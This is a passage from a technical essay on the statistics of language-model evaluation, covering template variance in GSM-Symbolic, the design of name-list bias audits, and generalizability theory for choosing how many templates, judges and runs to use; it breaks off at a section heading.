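Długosz and colleagues first used Wald tests, which divide the estimated effect by the standard error from a single fit and assume the result is normally distributed. They switched to resampling after several fits failed to converge. Across all their prompts and both versions of the regression, significance differed between the two methods in 14 of 132 tests. Eleven of the 14 effects were significant only in the Wald test, and five of those eleven came from fits that had not converged. For the main result, ten models would have had significant effects under the Wald tests, instead of eight.

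The missing random slope may explain part of this pattern. The regression has only a random intercept, so its standard error assumes that the drop in log-odds is the same in every template. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole templates, and a resample with more of the badly affected templates yields a larger drop, so the bootstrap captures some of the uncertainty that the regression omits. Adding a random slope would not have worked well with this dataset, because each template has only one original question, and one right-or-wrong answer is too little to estimate how much the drop varies between templates.

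Some resamples still gave warnings when fitted, and Długosz and colleagues discarded them. These were usually a small share, but for Gemma-2-2B only 1,207 of the 2,000 resamples remained. If the discarded resamples differ systematically from the rest, the interval for that model could be wrong.

### How much a non-significant drop means

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the drop is much less common than GSM-Symbolic implied, but their results don't establish this. Llama-3-8B counts as an affected model, with a drop of 7.6 points (odds ratio 0.49, *p* = 0.026). Its instruction-tuned version does not, although its estimated drop is practically the same at 7.1 points (odds ratio 0.48, *p* = 0.078).

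The tests could detect only large drops. However many variants there are, the comparison depends on 100 answers to the original questions, one per template. The reported *p*-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for a typical model, so a drop must be nearly ten points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average drop over the 20 models was 5.3 points. If every model's true drop had been 5.3 points, the tests would have flagged six or seven models on average, close to the eight they did flag.

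The count is about the same whether the templates are treated as a sample or as the whole subject of the claim. A claim about only these 100 templates can be tested by comparing the originals with the spread of the 50 sets. Nine models, the eight in the table and the instruction-tuned Llama, scored more than two standard deviations higher on the originals than on the average set. Most of the uncertainty comes from having a single original version of each problem, and the only way to reduce it is to make more templates. Making templates from all 1,319 GSM8K test questions would reduce the standard error to about one point.

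Pooling the models gives a more powerful test for a general drop. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. The ICLR Blogposts critique ran a pooled test on the original figures, using two sets of seven models chosen to be as unrelated as possible, and obtained two-sided *p*-values of 0.047 and 0.078. It called the evidence for a drop weak. With seven models, however, this test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.016, so it could not have produced very strong evidence.

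The pooled test is also limited because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be easy versions of their templates, every model's score will appear to drop. If the errors in the models' estimated drops have a correlation of 0.3, the average drop of 5.3 points has a standard error of about 2.0 and is clearly significant, but at a correlation of 0.6 or more it is no longer clearly significant. An analyst could check whether the drop is significant by resampling the templates while keeping all 20 models' answers to each template together, or by fitting one regression with random effects for both templates and language models.

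The more plausible reading is therefore a general drop of about five points, partly due to larger numbers in the questions. The data do not show whether the rest comes from leaked questions, weak reasoning, or both.

All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion parameters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on ten variants of each template, and computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. It focused on the irrelevant clauses, which had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original study. Newly written clauses of the same kind again caused a large drop, but many were ambiguous, such as a remark that the same item had a different price last month. On the 117 of 945 questions whose added clause was clearly irrelevant, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and no drop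 was distinguishable from zero. This sample is too small to rule out a true drop of a few points, but it does rule out one of 30 points.

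## Name lists crossed with templates in tests of bias

Tests of bias use names to draw conclusions about social groups, whereas GSM-Symbolic draws no conclusions from the names in its word problems. A researcher picks a few names to represent each of two groups, puts every name into every template, and reports the difference between the groups' average scores. The conclusion is meant to cover people whose names are not on the list and situations that no template describes, so both the names and the templates are samples. Names and templates are also crossed, so clustering standard errors on templates alone misses the variation between names.

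The design comes from labour economics. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers otherwise identical résumés under different names, and the White-sounding names received more callbacks than the Black-sounding ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews studies that applied this method, called a *correspondence audit*, to language models. In one audit, names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates. In another, the preference for White over Hispanic applicants depended on the prompt.

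### The variance of a gap between two groups

Let $x_n$ be ½ if name *n* belongs to the first group and −½ if it belongs to the second. The score of name *n* in template *t* is then

$$s_{nt} = \mu + u_t + (\delta + v_t)\,x_n + w_n + r_{nt}$$

Here δ is the average gap between the groups, and $u_t$ is the template's difficulty. The interaction between template and group, $v_t$, is how much the gap in that template differs from the average gap (a random slope, with variance τ_v²). The name's offset $w_n$ has variance η². The residual $r_{nt}$, with variance σ², contains any effect specific to that name in that template, plus random variation in the answer. Each name belongs to only one group, so it has no separate interaction with group, and its offset contributes directly to the measured gap.

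With *T* templates and *M* names per group, the variance of the estimated gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\tau_v^2}{T} + \frac{2\eta^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{MT}$$

The difficulty of the templates cancels out, but the names do not, and their term does not contain *T*.

Suppose that the score is a model's probability of approving an application. The gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of five percentage points, names within a group vary by two points, and the residual standard deviation is five points. With 15 templates and five names per group, the three terms are 1.67, 1.60 and 0.67, so the standard error is √3.93, or 1.98 points. Other designs give these standard errors, in percentage points:

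| Templates | Names per group | Correct | Clustered on templates only | Clustered on names only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 5 | 1.98 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| 150 | 5 | 1.35 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| 1,500 | 5 | 1.27 | 0.15 | 1.27 |
| 15 | 50 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With five names per group, adding templates cannot bring the standard error below √1.6, or 1.26 points. A standard error clustered on templates does not reflect this limit, because every template contains the same ten names, and chance in choosing them shifts all the templates' gaps equally. If the two groups do not differ, a test clustered on templates still finds a significant gap about 13% of the time with 15 templates, 48% with 150 and 81% with 1,500. This is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again, with names in place of words and templates in place of participants.

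A short list of names also requires a larger multiplier. When the name term dominates, ten names in two groups leave eight degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96. With 1,500 templates, the interval is then about ±2.9 points, compared with ±0.3 from clustering on templates.

### Three ways to count both lists

*Crossed random effects* put both lists into one regression. In common statistical software, the model above is written `score ~ group + (1 + group | template) + (1 | name)`. Baayen and colleagues recommended such models for experiments with participants and words, and Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommended them to social psychologists in 2012. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) applies them to gender bias in masked language models, which fill in a missing word. Its models have random intercepts for the templates and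 for the trait words.

With few names, the regression may not reliably separate the effects of names from the effect of the group, since each name occurs in only one group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had this problem in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* when they extended a sample of ranked job applications. Their regression assigned the variance to the name term and returned an interval five times wider than before, although the new sample was four times larger. They switched to standard errors clustered on the sets of four applications that each model ranked together. This gave sensible intervals, but the intervals no longer accounted for how the results might vary with other names.

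*Two-way clustered standard errors*, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller set out in 2011, do not require a model of the offsets. The analyst adds the variance clustered on templates to the variance clustered on names, then subtracts the item-level variance, which both contain. In the example with 15 templates and five names per group, the shared part is the residual term, so the result is 2.33 + 2.27 − 0.67 = 3.93, as before. With short lists, the analyst should first subtract each template's average from its scores. Otherwise the item-level variance includes differences in difficulty between templates, which have no effect on the gap, and subtracting that variance can make the final estimate negative.

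The *pigeonhole bootstrap* resamples both lists. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, developed it for data such as film ratings, where customers are crossed with films. For a gap between two groups of names, it works as follows:

1. Draw *T* templates at random from the *T* in the dataset, putting each back before the next draw.
2. Separately, draw *M* names in the same way from each group's list.
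3. Include each item as many times as its template and its name came up, multiplied together. If the template came up twice and the name three times, the item enters six times.
4. Compute the gap on the new dataset.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times and take the standard deviation of the gaps.

The method uses only the name-template pairs in the dataset, so it also works when some pairs are missing. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends it to three or more crossed lists, such as names, templates and job titles.

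McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. Owen shows that the pigeonhole bootstrap gives a conservative overestimate of the variance when both lists are long, because it counts the residual term about three times. This excess is negligible in Owen's Netflix data, which has 100 million ratings, whereas an ordinary bootstrap understates the contribution of differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

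Short name lists cause an error in the other direction, because the bootstrap understates the spread, as it does with few templates. With five names per group, it makes the name term a fifth too small. In the example with 15 templates, the two errors nearly offset, and the pigeonhole standard error is about 2.1 points instead of 2.0. With 1,500 templates, the name term is almost all that remains, and the bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.15 points instead of 1.27. Multiplying the name term by *M*/(*M* − 1) corrects the understatement.

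### What happened when researchers changed the templates

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 templated yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. One version of the prompts stated the person's age, race and gender. Another gave an age and a name, using ten first names for each combination of race and gender. They fitted a mixed model to the log-odds of "yes", with random effects that let both the baseline and the effect of each demographic attribute vary by question.

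When prompts stated demographics, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. When names indicated race and gender instead, the effects were much smaller, though still significant for every group except Black people. The random effects account for variation across decisions, but Tamkin and colleagues list none for names, so the intervals for the name version are probably too narrow. This matters most for effects close to zero.

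Earlier work had used far fewer templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of four published bias tests by hand and ran them on RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. One test had a single template with about two million items. For each item, the model judged whether a sentence implies the same sentence with a gendered word in place of an occupation, and the right answer was always "neutral". Changing the template from active to passive voice moved the difference between genders in the share of neutral answers from −0.114 to 0.175. Resampling the two million items would have given either figure a standard error of about 0.001.

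In a second test, the original template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

For sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 reworded templates changed category among "higher scores for men", "higher scores for women" and "no significant difference". The changes are less dramatic than that count suggests. Only one template reversed direction, and nine went from a significant male advantage to no significant difference, which can happen when the gap barely changes.

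Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, changed two bias benchmarks in ways they thought should not affect social bias, such as adding a clause or negating a verb. Negation reduced one older model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to another model. However, "the doctor did not buy a bagel" may not test the same association as "the doctor bought a bagel".

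Selvam and colleagues also kept the templates fixed and drew 100 random subsets of the list of occupations, each with a tenth of the words. The scores of three models overlapped so much that the models' ranking often changed. Subsets this small overstate the full list's standard error about threefold. But the overlap persisted with random halves of the list, whose spread roughly equals that standard error. A list of occupations therefore adds variation to the scores, as a list of names does.

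Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rewrite all 70 questions in other styles, including a bulleted list and an emotional plea, and found that the effects changed in size but not in direction. This is compatible with the large shifts described above, because an average over 70 templates can stay stable while individual templates change a great deal, provided that the changes are not all in the same direction. In a test with only one template, any such change directly alters the result.

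### How much the choice of names matters in recent models

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In each domain they crossed 12 profiles with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. When the models rated job applicants one at a time from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than White names, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.07. None of the 36 planned comparisons across the three domains was significant after correction for multiple tests.

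The estimated standard deviation between names was only 0.004, in units of the scores' standard deviation. With ten names per group, this variation contributes a standard error of about 0.002 to a gap between groups, which is negligible compared with the reported interval. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that leaving out any one name moved no main result by more than 0.02. This check is weaker than it looks, because removing one of ten names shifts the group's average by only a ninth of that name's deviation from the average.

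When the crossing is incomplete, differences between templates can look like bias. In a side experiment to test other wordings of the instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran gave each application only some of the names. The applications that happened to get Black names were weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those that got White names. Comparing names on the same applications shrank one apparent gap from −0.32 points to −0.01.

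A fully crossed design can show each name separately. When four copies of one profile appeared side by side, the models ranked them equal every time, whether the copies differed only in names from different groups or only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described the name comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without being offered that answer. These ties do not show how a model treats applicants who differ in both profile and name.

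Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, replaced the whole list of names. They asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice, using three lists of 200 names with little overlap. For each prompt they measured how much adding a name changed the average answer, and these changes had a correlation of about 0.99 between lists. The changes for Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99, so most of the agreement between lists comes from the effect of adding any name at all. It is therefore little evidence about whether the gap between groups is stable. Each list also had 50 names for each combination of race and gender, so the result is not evidence about lists of five.

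*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants for 6,006 job postings, with names drawn at random from published lists for each item. Each name recurs in many pairs, so even with random draws, the number of names on the lists limits how precisely the study can describe Black and White names in general.

Names can also matter for individual applicants without producing a gap between groups. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, using 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups. The wording differed more between names than between reruns of the same name, but no group was consistently better off. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which found no overall effect of Indian names, one model scored the same altered résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another. In the variance formula,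 such effects belong to the residual and average out over many names and templates, but they still affect the person with that name and résumé.

Some bias tests report the spread across several groups instead of a gap between two. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured the range between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores. In an earlier draft, they divided this range by the difference between two identical runs and interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But the range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so the ratio would be large even if there were no disparity. With a corrected test, they found small differences in hiring in four of the model and prompt combinations. White men's names scored lowest in all four.

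### What else a name conveys

A longer list of names makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but the gap may not be due to race or gender. Suppose race has no effect on a model's scores, each step down in social class lowers them by two points, and the Black names on the list suggest a class one step lower on average. The expected gap is two points, however many names and templates the researcher uses. No resampling method corrects this, because each one redraws the same kind of names. As the list grows, the interval narrows around two points, even though the effect of race is zero.

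The names commonly used to signal race can also signal social class. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites work by Gaddis, who found that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group when highly educated mothers in that group often choose it. Researchers who pick names that clearly identify a group are therefore likely to pick names that also suggest less education. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) keeps the 20 most distinctive names for each gender in each ethnic group. This makes the signal clearer, but these names are not a random sample of the group's names. Morla and colleagues asked models what the names in their study suggested and found that the social status models perceived varied with the intended race.

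Less distinctive names, on the other hand, may not signal race clearly. When Tamkin and colleagues asked people to guess the race associated with each name in the study, they guessed correctly for all the White and Asian names but for only 58% of the Black names. This may partly explain the weak effect of Black names on Claude 2.

If the names on a list vary enough in age, popularity and class within each group, a regression can separate their effects. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small open language models which of two first names fitted a sentence better, using 30 sentences and lists of 500 names for each gender and decade. In their mixed model, the order of the two names had the largest effect, followed by the gender, age, popularity and race associated with each name. The estimated effect of a White-associated name was positive in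 three language models and slightly negative in two.

Bhetwal and colleagues report a general preference for older names, but this result depends partly on their templates, which include a 45th birthday, a pension contribution and a 20-year school reunion. A name from the 1980s is a sensible choice for a 45th birthday, and including more sentences about starting high school could have reversed the overall preference.

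Another check is to convey race without names. Tonneau and colleagues used names, but also explicit statements, African American English and earlier conversations with Black and White users. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave estimated racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. This shows that the cues gave different results, although each gap alone may not have been significant. It does not show which cue measures the effect of race correctly, because the other cues have confounds too. Dialect, for example, also changes the grammar and formality of a request.

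Whether the confounding matters depends on the claim. A researcher can use the unadjusted gap to test whether a screening system disadvantages applicants called Lakisha or Jamal, since anything those names suggest can affect how the system treats those applicants. To attribute the gap to race, the researcher needs names matched on class, age and popularity, or a regression that adjusts for them.

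## Generalizability theory for dividing the variance and choosing how many templates

A researcher planning a bias test can add names or templates. A safety test may also involve several judges, several wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. Each addition costs money, and some reduce the error far more than others. *Generalizability theory* is a method for estimating how much variance comes from each source and then choosing how many names, templates, judges, wordings and runs to use. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurements, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference.

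### Facets and the conditions a researcher would accept

The *object of measurement* is what the scores should tell apart, such as pupils in a school exam or language models on a leaderboard. A *facet* is a set of similar measurement conditions. Templates form one facet, and fillers, judges and runs can form others. The *universe of admissible observations* contains every measurement condition the researcher would accept as valid.

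Researchers have to decide what belongs in this universe, because the data cannot determine it. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025; first published in 1992) describes a writing test for which one investigator might want college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters and another might want high-school teachers. For indirect object identification, a researcher would have to decide whether a passive sentence, or one with three people, still belongs to the same task.

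The *universe of generalization* is the set of conditions to which a conclusion extends, and it can be narrower than the universe of admissible observations. Templates are a random facet if the conclusion extends to new templates and a fixed facet if it does not.

### Estimating the variance components

A *G-study*, short for generalizability study, estimates how much each facet and each interaction contributes to the variance of a single score. In Brennan's hypothetical example, students write essays on several questions, and several raters score every essay:

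| Source | Variance of a single score | Variance of an average over three questions and two raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Questions | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Student × question | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student × rater | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Question × rater | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The large student-by-question component means that students rank differently from one question to another. Someone who writes well on one topic may write badly on the next. Differences between raters matter less, both in average strictness and in which students they favour.

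Software estimates the components by fitting a multilevel model with a random effect for each facet and interaction. When every combination of facet levels has the same number of scores, subtraction gives the same answer. The five templates discussed earlier, with 100 items each, had accuracies of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, and the variance of those five numbers is 0.039. Part of that variance comes from which fillers each template happened to get. Items within a template have an average variance of about 0.15, which adds 0.15/100, or 0.0015, to the variance of a template's accuracy. Subtracting this leaves 0.038 as the estimate of τ², so the estimated standard deviation between templates is 19 percentage points.

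When templates barely differ, the subtraction can give a negative estimate of template variance by chance. Analysts often set such an estimate to zero, according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education. A researcher who uses that zero to plan a larger dataset will conclude that extra templates would not help, even if the study had too few templates to detect the variation.

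### Errors for rankings and errors for thresholds

A *D-study*, or decision study, uses the components to predict the error of a design nobody has run yet. The analyst divides each component by the number of conditions averaged over. With three questions and two raters, the question component falls from 0.06 to 0.06/3 and the last component from 0.12 to 0.12/6, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

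Which components count as error depends on the decision. Suppose that several language models all answer the same *K* items from each of *T* templates. The models' average accuracies have variance $\sigma^2_m$. Templates differ in difficulty for all models alike ($\sigma^2_t$), and so do the items within a template ($\sigma^2_i$). A model can also be unusually good or bad at a particular template ($\sigma^2_{mt}$) or item ($\sigma^2_{mi}$, which includes chance in the answers). The *relative error* contains only the components that can change the order of the models:

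$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{TK}$$

The *absolute error* adds the components that raise or lower every model's score together:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{TK}$$

Only the relative error matters for a ranking, because an unusually hard set of templates lowers all the scores without changing their order. The absolute error matters when scores are compared with a threshold. If a company deploys a model only when its accuracy is at least 80%, a model that should have passed can fail because the templates were unusually hard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, makes the same distinction for judges. If one judge gives 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, the two may still rank the models identically.

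Each error has a matching coefficient between 0 and 1. The *generalizability coefficient* uses the relative error and the *index of dependability* uses the absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

In the earlier comparison of two models on 15 templates and 1,000 prompts, the template offsets correlated at 0.9 and the residuals at 0.5. The template variance of 0.016 therefore splits into 0.0144 for shared difficulty and 0.0016 for model-specific effects, and the residual variance of 0.144 splits equally into shared and model-specific parts of 0.072 each. The relative standard error is 1.3 percentage points, and the absolute standard error is 3.5. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the generalizability coefficient is 0.83 and the index of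 dependability is 0.43. The test would then rank these models fairly well but be a poor guide to whether any of them exceeds 80%.

The coefficients also depend on which models are in the comparison. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points instead of three, the coefficients would be 0.98 and 0.89, although each score would be as uncertain as before. Adding a few very weak models to a leaderboard therefore makes it look more reliable. For a decision about one model, the standard error in percentage points is easier to interpret.

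As in the comparison of two models, shared difficulty cancels only if every model answers the same templates. Otherwise, the relative error equals the absolute error. A G-study in which every model answers every template can predict the error with or without shared templates, because it estimates the shared and model-specific components separately.

Treating a facet as fixed raises the coefficients. Brennan's essay test has coefficients of 0.74 and 0.68 when both questions and raters are random. NCME recalculates them with the questions fixed and gets 0.88 and 0.86, because a student's particular strength on those three questions then counts as part of what the test measures. The scores are the same, but the conclusion now applies only to those questions instead of to writing in general.

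### How many templates for a thousand prompts

Templates and prompts have different costs, so a D-study for a templated dataset has to include both. Suppose that writing and checking a template costs $5 and running one prompt costs one cent. With the total fixed at 1,000 prompts, the variances of the example give:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Standard error of one model's accuracy | Standard error of the gap between two models | Cost for one model |
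| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 67 | 0.035 | 0.019 | $85 |
| 30 | 33 | 0.026 | 0.016 | $160 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.013 | $510 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.012 | $2,510 |

Going from 15 templates to 100 halves the standard error of a model's accuracy. Going from 100 to 500 reduces it by only a quarter and costs another $2,000. At 100 templates, the template term of the variance (0.00016) is already close to the item term (0.000144), and adding templates cannot reduce the item term while the number of prompts stays at 1,000. The gap between two models depends much less on templates, so even going from 15 to 100 improves the precision of its estimate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

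Keeping the total at 1,000 prompts is itself a poor choice at these prices. If a template costs $c_t$ and a prompt costs $c_p$, a fixed budget gives the smallest error for one model's accuracy when the number of prompts per template is

$$K = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_p}}$$

Here σ/τ is 3 and the price ratio is 500, so the best number of prompts per template is about 67. The $510 that buys 100 templates with ten prompts each could instead buy 90 templates with 67 prompts each, which lowers the standard error from 0.017 to 0.014. If every prompt cost a dollar, perhaps because a person had to grade the answer, the best number would be about seven. Because the formula does not include the budget, a researcher with more money should write more templates and keep the number of prompts per template the same.

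The number of templates needed depends on the decision. Suppose a pilot study puts a model's accuracy near 80% and the threshold for using it is 75%. A standard error of 2.5 points would put the threshold two standard errors away, which takes about 34 templates with 1,000 prompts. A threshold of 79% would need a standard error of half a point. Adding templates can't achieve that without more prompts, because the item term alone contributes a standard error of 1.2 points.

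These predictions assume that new templates vary as much as the old ones. An author's four-hundredth template for the same task may closely resemble an earlier one, in which case it reduces the error by less than the formula predicts.

### Judges, items and wordings in Messing's evaluations

Messing applies G-studies and D-studies to evaluations of language models, including a safety test in which models also act as judges. Messing took 36 test prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected responses from four models. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a test prompt and one response. Three judge models then labelled every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judging instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

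For one judge at one temperature, and leaving out the interactions with temperature, the predicted variance of the average over *N* items, *V* wordings and *R* repetitions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_\phi}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\alpha\phi}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_\epsilon}{NVR}$$

where the components belong to items, wordings, their interaction and the residual. More repetitions shrink only the last term, and more items do nothing to the wording term.

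Messing then divided the variance of a single label. Judges' disagreements about particular items account for 43.9% of it, and wording and temperature account for less than 5% each. The share for disagreements stays between 33% and 45% when any one of the three judges is left out, so no single judge is responsible for them.

The shares of variance can be very different for an average score than for a single score, as another of Messing's datasets shows. When judges rated the ideology of 150 items on a five-point scale, disagreements about particular items made up 12.8% of the variance of a single rating, and differences in the judges' average ratings made up 1.7%. For a single judge, averaging over the 150 items divides the 12.8 by 150 and leaves the 1.7 unchanged. A component that contributes little to the variance of a single score can therefore account for most of the error in an average.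 Before using a published share to plan a study, readers need to know whether it describes a single score or an average.

Each source's share of the variance also depends on the scale of the analysis. The judges labelled 94% of the safety items as safe. When Messing refitted the single-label analysis on the log-odds scale, the share from disagreements about particular items rose from 44% to 87%.

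The D-study for the safety items supports using several judges rather than many repeated runs. Compared with one wording, one judge and one run, a design with three wordings and three judges cuts the standard error by 49% and needs nine times as many evaluations. Using all five wordings and eight runs needs 120 times as many evaluations as the simplest design and cuts the error by only a further 3%.

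MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, has known right answers, so no judge is needed. Differences between items within a category account for 43% of the total variance, differences in which questions suit which models for 21%, and wording by itself for less than 1%. Messing also compared three ways of spending the same budget on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The two that used a single wording stopped improving once they had covered every question. The design from the D-study averaged over several wordings and ended with about half the error. Once the budget covers every question in a fixed pool, even a small effect of wording can make up most of the remaining error.

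#### Why the small shares do not apply to content templates

Messing's wordings are instruction templates. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them as equivalent rephrasings, and every item appeared under all of them. Messing treats the resulting estimates as a lower bound on sensitivity to wording, since people might write more varied versions. Changing the wording leaves the MMLU question or safety response the same, whereas changing a content template replaces the question itself. In Messing's analysis, differences between content templates would therefore be part of the item variance, which is the largest component on MMLU. In GSM-Symbolic, templates accounted for about half of the variance in Phi-2's scores. The small share for wording on MMLU is therefore not a reason to write only a few word problems, because it doesn't include the variance between content templates.

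Messing's equation can accommodate content templates by dividing the item effect into one part for the item's category and another for the item itself. But the categories in these studies are fixed lists of hazards or school subjects, so the formula divides the variance between categories by the number of items. An analyst who entered 15 templates as categories and kept that formula would divide the variance between templates, 0.016, by the 1,000 items instead of the 15 templates, which is the same mistake as resampling items. Messing notes that when the categories are themselves a sample, the formula needs another term, the category variance divided by the number of categories.

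### Repeated runs and families of prompts

Many researchers check a model's ratings by running the same prompt several times. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists, shows that this check can reveal little. In its example, three language models rate 120 requests from English learners for more time on an assignment. Each model rates each request's appropriateness from 0 to 5, with four wordings of the scoring instructions and five runs per wording. All 7,200 ratings are simulated, so the results illustrate the method and do not describe any real model.

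Agreement between runs of the same wording and model is between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The generalizability coefficient of a single rating is only 0.74. Runs of one combination share the same wording and the same model, so whatever is peculiar to that combination recurs every time and looks like a real difference between the requests. The D-study compares ways of adding calls:

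| Wordings | Models | Runs | Calls per request | Generalizability coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Running one combination of wording and model five times raises the coefficient less than making four calls spread over two wordings and two models. Kishore also gave the simulated ratings a deliberate flaw by making the models reward longer requests more than human raters do. Because every combination shares this preference, it raises the coefficient instead of lowering it. The flaw appeared only when Kishore compared the models' ratings with human ones and related the difference to length.

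*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) treats whole prompting strategies as a facet in a study of real ratings. Sixteen language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching, using three families of prompts: a basic one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates the retrieval of reference material. Hardy and Kim compared each rating with an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, and divided up the variance of the squared difference. Because they were measuring error, a high coefficient means that the models consistently make large errors on the same lessons.

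The median share of variance was 2% for the prompt family alone and 7% for the choice of model. Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the prompt or the model is unlikely to bring the ratings reliably closer to what pupils learn. However, the interaction of model, prompt family and transcript accounts for another 14%, so the prompt can matter considerably for a given model and lesson, but its effect does not carry over to other lessons. The 95% interval for the 2% share runs from 0 to 58%, because three prompt families give very little information about how much such families vary.

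### Few levels, and facets that never vary

Kishore's simulated study has the same problem. The estimated variance between wordings is 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996, and the variance between models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings. If only a few suitable models exist, researchers can instead treat them as fixed and limit the conclusion to those models.

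Messing suggests that a pilot study with 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions is enough to identify the largest variance component. This may work when the item or judge component is by far the largest. But if wording effects are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from two wordings can easily be from 3% to 224% of the true value, so such a pilot cannot show that wording is unimportant.

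Uncertainty in the estimated template variance carries over to the D-study. If a pilot with 15 templates and 1,000 prompts gives a template variance of 0.016, the 95% interval is about 0.008 to 0.043. The predicted standard error for 100 templates is then between 0.015 and 0.024, with a point estimate of 0.017. A researcher who needs a standard error below 0.02 should write more than 100 templates, or write them in stages and repeat the G-study after each stage.

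A test with one template gives no estimate of how much templates vary. NCME, following Brennan, calls this the *problem of one*. The analysis has to leave out the template facet, whose effects are then mixed up with those of something else. Suppose the models in the earlier example, whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points, all answer 1,000 prompts from a single template. Each model's strength or weakness on that template looks like part of its general ability. We would expect a G-study of these data to give a generalizability coefficient of about 0.97 for the ranking, but the correct value for a ranking meant to hold on other templates is 0.35.

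## How far benchmark scores move when the wording changes

Most measurements of sensitivity to wording vary the instruction template and leave the benchmark's questions as they are. Others reword the questions but keep the right answers. Both designs test every question in every wording, so a difference in average score between wordings can't be due to one having harder questions. A new content template replaces the question and can have a much larger effect, as it did in GSM-Symbolic. The results below therefore don't show how many content templates a dataset needs.

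### Early measurements

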